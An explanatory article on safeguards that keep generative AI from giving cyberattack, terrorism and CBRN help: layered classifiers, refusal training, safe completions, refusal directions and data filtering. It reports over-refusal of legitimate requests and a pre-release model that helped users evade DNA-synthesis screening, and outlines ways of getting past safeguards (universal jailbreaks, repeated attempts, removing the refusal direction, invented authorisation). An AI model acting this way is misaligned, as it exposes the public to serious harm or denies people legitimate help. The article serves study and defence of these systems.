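# Blocking Cyberattack, Terrorism and CBRN Information in Generative AI Systems

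## What has to be blocked, and where a system can block it

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images or sound in response to a request. The best known are chatbots built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can explain most subjects that people have written about. Some of this information could help people do serious harm, and developers and governments pay special attention to information about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A safeguard is any measure that makes a system less likely to help with these. A refusal occurs when the model itself declines all or part of a request, and a block occurs when a component outside the model stops the request or the answer.

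The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), written for companies that develop or provide AI systems, includes a test of whether a system blocks information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or CBRN. An evaluator gives the system test data in which such information appears in the input or the expected answer, then checks whether the system leaves it out or rejects the output. Japan's Digital Agency (2026) repeats the wording as an example measure in DS-920, its guideline for government purchases of generative AI. A system can pass by refusing outright or by answering only the harmless part of a question. The test item has no pass mark. It also includes no harmless requests for comparison, so a system that refused everything would pass.

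### How the three domains differ

Most of the danger in the CBRN domain lies in a few hard steps. Much of the general science is already on the internet, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, lists acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures as obstacles a novice still faces. A model matters most where it can supply the practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory, for example by working out why a procedure failed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on protecting its Claude models, is mainly about people with a basic scientific education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges some doubt about this focus, because a novice might instead get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without the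 model. It describes its protection as weaker where a little guidance is enough.

The same principles of nuclear physics govern reactors and weapons, as Anthropic points out, but a system can explain to a student how a reactor produces heat and still withhold the details that only a weapon needs. The line is harder to draw in biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) uses both cases to explain why the company blocks Fable 5, one of its most capable models, from helping with a good deal of legitimate research.

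In cybersecurity the same code serves attackers and defenders. If someone asks a model to find and repair a weakness in a program, finding it is the same work whether they own the program or want to break into it, and the answer may be identical word for word. Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It therefore sorts requests by their defensive value into four groups, which IT Brief New Zealand lists as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited because defenders have almost no use for it, while exploiting a vulnerability counts as high-risk dual use. Anthropic blocks both groups on its Opus and Sonnet models, but security professionals can apply for an exemption for high-risk dual use. Strict blocking does more harm to legitimate users in cybersecurity than in CBRN,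 because security teams find and test weaknesses every day, while few people have a legitimate need for the hardest steps towards a CBRN weapon.

With terrorism, intent often matters more than topic. A traveller who wants to avoid the crowds might ask when a railway station is busiest, and the answer is on the station's own website. A system should not answer the same question if the user has threatened to hurt people in several earlier messages. A historian's question about the ideology of a terrorist group, on the other hand, sounds alarming but is harmless. No list of forbidden facts can separate these cases, because the evidence is in the rest of the conversation. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, has tested for something close to this. It found GPT-6 Astra safer than its predecessor in severe scenarios where the danger emerges from context without an explicit request, and also when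 users ask for help planning violent attacks.

There is less public evidence on terrorism than on cyberattacks or CBRN. Most of leading developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on CBRN, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The frameworks usually have no separate heading for terrorism, although xAI's names it among the scenarios that call for stronger safeguards.

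### The path of one request

Suppose a user of a chat service uploads a scientific article about a disease-causing bacterium and asks the model to explain one of the methods in it. The developer and the service can prevent a harmful answer at six places.

The earliest place to block dangerous information is the training data, from which the developer can remove dangerous documents months before a user types anything. This filtering tries to keep the knowledge out of the model, while every later safeguard tries to control what the model does with it. The effect of filtering also remains when the model is copied, which matters for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs such a model on a private computer has no outside filter to get past and can train the refusals away. But the developer must choose which documents to remove long before knowing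 who will ask about them or why. Filtering therefore suits the narrow, technical steps of CBRN better than it suits cybersecurity, where removing the attacker's knowledge also removes the defender's, and it does very little in the railway station example. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering alongside other safeguards and reports that filtered models resisted some attacks better once the researchers added circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful material.

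The account check comes next. The provider may know the user's name, employer and past violations, which nothing typed into a conversation can prove. Providers close accounts that they link to criminal activity, and some screen customers before granting access. Account checks can also give users more access. Anthropic vets some organisations by hand and then lifts certain blocks for them, an arrangement known as verified access. An account check alone doesn't show whether a request is dangerous, because a user with a clean record can still ask for something dangerous, and so can someone using a stolen password.

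Then an input classifier, a smaller automated model, labels the request as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says these checks run on every request to the Fable models and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The uploaded article could therefore trigger a block even if the typed question is innocent. This is the only point where the service can stop a conversation before the model has produced any answer. Because the classifier has to label the request without the answer, it can miss a vague question that draws out a dangerous reply or block an alarming question that has a safe one.

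If the request passes, the next safeguard is the model's own refusal training. The large model usually interprets context better than a small classifier. It is also the only safeguard that can write a partial answer, such as one that explains what the bacterial method is for but not how to perform it. Its weakness is that the same network produces the refusal and contains the dangerous knowledge, and the user's words affect both. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models then available. Developers have since begun to monitor activity inside the network for warning signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists internal computations as something developers can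 monitor, and OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations when it released GPT-5.6.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so unlike the earlier checks, it can examine the text that would reach the user. A request disguised well enough to get past the input classifier and the model may still produce a plainly harmful answer. Anthropic uses one family of classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers, on both inputs and outputs. On the Fable models, a block can come after the user has already received part of the answer.

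When a request to one of these models is blocked, it often falls back to a less capable model. In September 2026, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking went to Opus 4.8, and the system notified the user. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Attempts to extract a model's private reasoning get no fallback.

The last place is the provider's log of finished conversations. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the provider can run slower and more powerful classifiers there. It can also compare conversations. Thirty questions asked over six weeks may each look like ordinary coursework and form a pattern only when read together. Anthropic expects this pattern from a novice trying to build a weapon. Review comes too late to block the answers it examines, but the provider can use what it finds to close an account or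 retrain a classifier. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak.

### Counting the mistakes

All of these safeguards make two kinds of error. A small table with invented numbers can illustrate the usual measures of error. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are legitimate.

| | Refused or blocked | Answered | Total |
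|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The 10 harmful requests that the system answered are false negatives. The false negative rate is their share of all harmful requests, 10 out of 100, or 10%. The 45 legitimate requests that the system stopped are false positives, and the false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Refusing or blocking a legitimate request is also called over-refusal. The over-refusal rate equals the false positive rate of the whole system, but it can differ from that of a single classifier, because the model may refuse legitimate requests that the classifier let through.

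The refusal rate is the share of all requests that the system stopped, here 135 out of 1,000, or 13.5%. It depends heavily on the mix of requests tested. The same system would refuse 90% of a set made up only of harmful requests and 5% of a set made up only of legitimate ones. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request in that evaluation deserved a refusal, the false negative rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. The 91.5% figure doesn't measure how often Astra refuses defenders, which was a concern Fortune raised. OpenAI says that Astra avoids unnecessary refusals better than its predecessor, but that claim is about a different set of requests.

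Harmful requests make up a much smaller share of real traffic than they do in the table. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the error rates stay the same, the system still stops 90 of them and misses 10, but it now also stops 49,995 legitimate requests, about 555 for every harmful one it stops. A false positive rate that looks tolerable in a laboratory can therefore make a product unusable for people whose legitimate work is close to what the system blocks. Developers respond by lowering the rate, which sometimes makes the system less secure. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was aiming for fewer false positives in its deployed classifiers than in an earlier version that outside testers had attacked, and that the deployed system might therefore be less robust.

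The two errors are linked because a classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system acts. In a passage on harmful images, the Japan AI Safety Institute explains that a high threshold lets more attacks through and a low one catches more harmless material. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic chose to block almost all biology and described the harmless requests caught near the boundary as a safety margin. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, whereas a more accurate classifier can reduce both. Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which let many more harmless questions through. The company wrote that the new version still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content, which is somewhat reassuring but less informative than a measured false negative rate.

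### Why developers layer safeguards

Every safeguard misses something, so developers use several, hoping that one will catch what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth. They often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only where the holes line up.

The benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one of them. The paper is about training AI systems to behave safely in general, but the same calculation applies to filters and refusals.

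Multiplying the failure rates is a shortcut that only independence permits. The correct rule for two layers is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term equals the second layer's ordinary miss rate only if the two layers' misses are independent. They usually aren't, because a request that gets past one classifier tends to be strange or well disguised, which makes it more likely to get past the other. Without independence, the combination is guaranteed only to miss no more than its best layer does. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered safeguards, proves this bound and warns that layers fail together when they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. Such sharing is common. For example, if a developer trains the input and output classifiers from one set of written rules that omits some danger, both classifiers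 will probably miss it.

Another invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, the model's refusal training misses 20% and an output classifier misses 10%. If they fail independently, 0.2% of harmful requests get through all three. Now suppose the miss rates stay the same, but 5% of harmful requests take a form that all three layers miss because none was trained on anything similar, and the layers fail independently on the rest. About 5% of harmful requests then get through, roughly 25 times as many. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, so a developer has to run the same harmful requests through all of them and count the ones that every layer missed.

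Attackers make matters worse by searching for the shared weakness and reusing it. If failures were independent from one question to the next, a novice who needs dozens of answers would face dozens of separate chances of being stopped. A universal jailbreak removes most of that protection, which is a large part of why Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Controls outside the AI system are valuable because they are less likely to share its weaknesses. For example, a company's screening of synthetic DNA orders does not depend on the chatbot's training data, so a trick that works on the chatbot gives no particular help with the order.

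Adding layers can also increase false positives, since any one layer can block a legitimate request. Three layers that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests will together block 5.9% if their mistakes are independent, and only 2% if they all block the same ones. Developers want layers to make independent mistakes on harmful requests, but the same independence means more legitimate requests are blocked, unless a flag from one layer leads to a closer check by another before the system blocks anything.

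## Experiments in training models to refuse

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. A model with only this training will continue a dangerous question with a plausible answer as readily as it would a harmless one. Developers train models to refuse in a later stage called post-training. They have changed their methods several times, mostly because each method failed to separate acceptable from unacceptable requests in some cases.

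### From example dialogues to written policies

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. People write dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the assistant's replies. The model quickly learns how to refuse but learns less about when not to, because no set of examples covers every harmless request that resembles a dangerous one.

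Preference learning gives the model something to compare. It writes two answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) also describes versions that need fewer human labels because an AI model critiques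 and scores the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is one of these.

Human preferences are an awkward way to teach a safety policy because the policy is left to the judgment of the people comparing answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) points out that without precise instructions, these people's choices can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. A company that changes its policy may also have to pay for new labels. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead wrote rules for the desired behaviour (a refusal should not be judgmental, for example) and had a language model grade each answer against them. Their method reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline that used human feedback. An F1 score combines two rates and is high only when both are high. OpenAI attributes the gain to a better balance between usefulness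 and safety.

Rule-based rewards give the rules only to the grader, whereas deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the model to reason about the policy itself. It requires a reasoning model, one that writes out a chain of thought before it replies. The developer gives the model a request, the written policy for that kind of request, and an instruction to consult the policy before answering. Another model with access to the policy judges the resulting reasoning and answers, and the developer discards the examples with unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the remaining requests and trains the model on them, keeping the reasoning that refers to the policy. After enough of these examples, the model recalls the relevant rules without a reminder. A round of reinforcement learning then rewards it for refusing correctly.

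Developers now combine these methods, still starting with examples and finishing with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's current models still reason about policies before they answer. The biggest change since 2024 is in what the reward measures.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI used it for o3, still had the model either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This works for openly malicious requests but works badly for dual-use ones.

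A model trained on outright refusal may answer or refuse a request for the same information depending on how it is worded. Suppose a woman's father has died and the details of his life insurance are in his email. If she asks, "What are all the ways to get back into an email account if you don't have the password?", the model may treat this as ordinary account recovery and answer in full, including methods that would work just as well on a stranger's account. If she asks, "How do I get into my dad's email without his password?", the model may refuse because she mentioned somebody else's account. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this inconsistency in o3, which answered one version of a dual-use question in detail and refused another version that asked for the same facts.

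Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is based on whether the answer would be safe to give. Either of the woman's questions should now get roughly the same reply. The model can explain that email providers often have a procedure for the accounts of people who have died, that she will probably need to prove the man's death and her relationship to him, and that his bank statements may show which insurer he paid. She can do what she needed to do with this information, but it would be of little use to a thief who typed the same words, because the reply leaves out techniques for getting past a login.

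Training starts from the deliberative alignment recipe, but the example answers now come in three forms. The model gives a direct answer when the request is harmless, a high-level answer without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright, and otherwise a polite refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goal in some other way, such as a well-explained refusal that suggests a safe alternative. The reward is their product:

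r = h × s

Invented scores for the email question show the effect.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including ways to defeat the login | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| The official procedure and other ways to trace the policy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus a detail that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

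The dangerous answer gets zero reward however helpful it is, and the bare refusal gets very little. A simple reward for correct refusal would have given the bare refusal full marks if the policy classed the request as one to refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness strictly within the policy, but as the last row shows, multiplying the two scores lets higher helpfulness offset lower safety. In this example, the extra detail increases the reward whenever the safety score stays above 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. How often that happens in practice depends on how much the grader lowers the safety score for small violations.

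OpenAI also had to rewrite the policy, because its old rules on illicit behaviour classified requests and barely covered answers. The new test is whether an answer provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and targeted ideas all count towards this. A broad overview of well-known methods used by car thieves is acceptable. If a user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to other users.

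### What the comparison found

In the paper's most informative test, a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one to refuse outright and the other to give safe completions. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. OpenAI also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but they differ in many other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the training method.

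Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded the answers. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, the category that includes cybersecurity and biological risk. In the controlled pair, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. In the released pair, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points more often on malicious prompts.

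Yuan and colleagues report in a footnote that, in the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the model trained to refuse on malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing. They think the extra failures were probably minor, and their severity grades support this, since the safe-completion model's answers tended to be less harmful when it did fail. Even so, training a model to give partial help will sometimes lead it to give that help to malicious users, and a bare refusal is hard to improve on when a request is openly malicious.

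On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model gained more than a full point in helpfulness on a four-point scale. Most of that gain could come from politer and more informative refusals rather than from help with malicious requests, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and scores safety advice or a concrete alternative higher. OpenAI also averaged helpfulness only over the answers it had graded as safe, so the averages for two models cover different sets of answers if the models failed on different prompts.

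OpenAI ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk, where a fully detailed answer could be highly actionable, along with some harmless prompts that only looked risky. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal model and about half a point more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. Because these percentages cover only unsafe answers, they don't measure how likely a user is to receive a seriously harmful one.

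Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grades. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer.

| Human ratings | Outright refusal | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe, controlled experiment | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness, controlled experiment | 0.30 | 0.53 |
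| Share of answers rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between the released models. OpenAI chose reviewers with a good record on general knowledge work. They can tell whether an answer about car theft gives usable instructions, but it is less certain that they would notice the dangerous sentence in an answer about virology.

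All of these tests graded one answer at a time, and the reward does not measure the combined information in a long series of acceptable overviews.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, so that its refusals include an explanation and a constructive alternative. This is a more conservative design than safe completion because the model still refuses the same requests as before.

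### What refusal looks like inside the network

Researchers study how a model refuses by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A direction is a pattern across these numbers that can be strong, weak or absent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that each of the chat models studied had one direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful instructions. Suppressing the direction largely removed their ability to refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too.

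This was a weakness because post-training had left the dangerous knowledge in place, and refusal depended on a single simple feature. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can alter that feature, though users of a hosted chatbot cannot.

Later findings are more complicated but not much more reassuring. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two of the follow-ups. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found in the same year that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This is useful to defenders because a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) might detect that representation even when the model's output doesn't reveal it.

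*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal. Each had its own direction, and refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear questions or tasks beyond the model's ability. Steering the model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the directions did not offer a way to make a model stricter about, say, biological weapons alone. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The study attributes the similar trade-offs to a core of features common to all eleven kinds.

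Another weakness is that standard safety training often concentrates its effect on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found this in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-2 models. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. These models had learned how to begin a refusal but much less about what to do if an answer had already begun some other way, so the training did little to stop an attack that got past the opening words.

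This problem has proved easier to address. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at every position up to the 128th token. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged version. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one. The models trained in stages also better withstood attacks on the opening of the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal that an answer is harmful becomes clearer as the answer gets longer, although it is easy to read only at certain markers, by default the ones that introduce the assistant's turn. A system could therefore use this signal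 to check again partway through an answer.

These studies mostly used models whose internals researchers could inspect. How far the results apply to the largest commercial models is uncertain, because developers publish information about how those models behave but little about their internals.

### What current models do

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what is now OpenAI's main safety metric, the safe completion rate, which is the share of difficult conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. A refusal counts as safe, and so does a partial or full answer that contains nothing dangerous. Because refusals count as safe, OpenAI also plots the rate against helpfulness on legitimate requests. Astra did better on both measures than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found it less inclined to add judgmental caveats. OpenAI ran the main tests with safeguards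 outside the model switched off and built them from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI has also trained Astra specifically to resist jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote the prompts for one fixed test, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, a reasonable check that Astra hadn't just memorised the attacks it was trained on. Astra refused most of the prompts. Older models refused fewer, but OpenAI notes that the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models. The same caution may apply to Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on a set of cyber jailbreak tests. If attackers also tuned those prompts against older models, part of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol reflects how OpenAI made the test.

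GPT-6 Sol, the model behind paid ChatGPT accounts since October 2026, scored higher for safe refusal than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's system card. The score rose from 0.954 to 0.980 on prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, and from 0.945 to 0.971 on dual-use prompts. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, failures fell by roughly half, from 4.6% to 2.0% on the severe prompts and from 5.5% to 2.9% on the dual-use ones. This is a real improvement, but the model would still fail on one severe prompt in fifty.

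Anthropic's results have been less consistent. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different external safeguards, and tests of Mythos 5.1 better show what training alone has achieved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Written safety instructions at the start of each claude.ai conversation improved its handling of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 5 had shown the opposite pattern in June. In Anthropic's cyber-related coding tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It was also quicker to ask about the purpose of a task before starting it.

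OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts the company has flagged as high-risk. The woman looking for the insurance policy would notice no difference, while somebody whose account shows signs of hacking might get a shorter answer to the same question. Astra's refusals therefore depend partly on information from outside the conversation, which helps only if OpenAI has flagged the right accounts.

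### Relying on trained refusal alone

There is a decent case for using trained refusal as the only safeguard. It is cheap to run because the provider needs no second model to check each request and answer. It also benefits from the large model's ability to interpret context, which matters most for terrorism and violence. A developer who looked only at the 2026 scores might reasonably question the need for other safeguards.

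One way to get past a model's refusals is to keep trying. In OpenAI's hardest jailbreak test, an automated attacker adapts over several turns and can try again, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. If a model withstands 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that it withstands 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. A provider that monitors accounts would probably notice someone making a hundred attempts, but that safeguard is outside the model.

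The model also has no way to check what users tell it. Understanding context helps only if the context is true, and users can easily make it up. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverified claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. More training can make a model more sceptical, but it will then also refuse more users who are authorised.

Trained refusal can also weaken unintentionally between model versions. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes testing an early version of that model with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. The testers asked for help evading the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one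 and then continued to help with the evasion. This looks a lot like a safe completion that went wrong, because the method could still transfer to a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the commentator Mowshowitz, notes from OpenAI's list of highlights that the company also adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after noticing regressions in jailbreak resistance.

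A company that relied on trained refusal alone would have had to catch that failure before release or ship the model with it. OpenAI also had classifiers, and every version that SecureBio tested with the full production safeguards refused the whole task. Trained refusal is also a backup for classifiers. SecureBio points out that attackers may get past classifiers and that providers switch them off for some trusted users. For those users, the model's own refusal may be the only thing that can stop a harmful answer before it reaches them.

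## Experiments in keeping dangerous knowledge out of models

A jailbreak can draw out only what a model has learned. If a model had never learned the hard steps towards a biological weapon, an attacker would gain little by getting past its refusals. Developers have tried to keep such knowledge out of models by filtering the training data and by unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose information it has already learned. Filtering has held up much better in tests, though it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that a user supplies in the prompt.

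### Filtering the training data

The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, which researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford first posted in August 2025. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. The documents containing that knowledge were scattered among hundreds of millions of others.

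Their method starts with a keyword search. A language model drew up the list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology, and any document that contains fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks. Over 90% of documents pass this search. It may still flag harmless documents, such as a leaflet on how coughing spreads pathogens, so a small classifier then estimates the probability that each flagged document is dangerous. The researchers remove documents that score above a threshold and keep the rest. They replace the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier has cleared, so that the model still learns ordinary science. They then train a new model from scratch, because any model already trained on the original data has learned what they want to keep out.

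The classifier is optional. The researchers filtered the main body of training data with the keywords alone, which removed 8.42% of documents. For a shorter final training stage on higher-quality text, they made one version of the data with the keywords alone, which removed 9.36%, and another with the classifier, which removed 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

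The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The researchers trained the unfiltered one until it got about half the questions right on a four-option test of weapons-related biology, where guessing gives 25%. Without the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options visible, they again scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit-breaking lowered the score further. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

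The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Circuit-breaking, one such safeguard, wore off quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores.

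The filtered models' weak point was information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions meant to be hard for a non-expert without the right scientific abstract and trivial with it, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood attacks that combined retraining with supplied text.

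In the same month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways of detecting CBRN documents. On artificial test documents, the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions (an F1 score of 0.96), followed by a much smaller model that Anthropic had trained for the task (0.94). Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Anthropic scanned it with the small model and tried Sonnet as a second step. With the second step, the resulting model did slightly better on CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data, the opposite of the intended effect. Anthropic suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, so a classifier's test score may be a poor predictor of how well it filters.

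With the small model alone, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Anthropic's headline figure of 33% is the reduction in that margin. Performance on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The drop in harmful knowledge was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that the EleutherAI team deliberately removed too much, while Anthropic chose a threshold that left harmless abilities intact. Anthropic's unfiltered model also knew little about the subject, and Anthropic did not test whether retraining would bring the knowledge back.

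### Unlearning, and what it leaves behind

In 2024, filtering training data seemed impractical to many researchers because it meant repeating the most expensive stage of training. Unlearning was attractive because developers could apply it to an existing model.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests models for dangerous knowledge with roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous material but not itself hazardous. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. Both 2025 filtering experiments used questions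 from this benchmark.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It retrains the model to reduce the sum of two penalties:

total = forget penalty + α × retain penalty

forget penalty = average of ‖new activations − c·u‖² over hazardous text

retain penalty = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² over ordinary text

Here *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* is a number that makes the target large, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The forget penalty pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless pattern that later layers can't use. The retain penalty keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

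The table shows accuracy before and after RMU, in per cent. The last column is MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The drop in neighbouring subjects was larger than the small one in the last column. RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which many students need. Li and colleagues did not apply it to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

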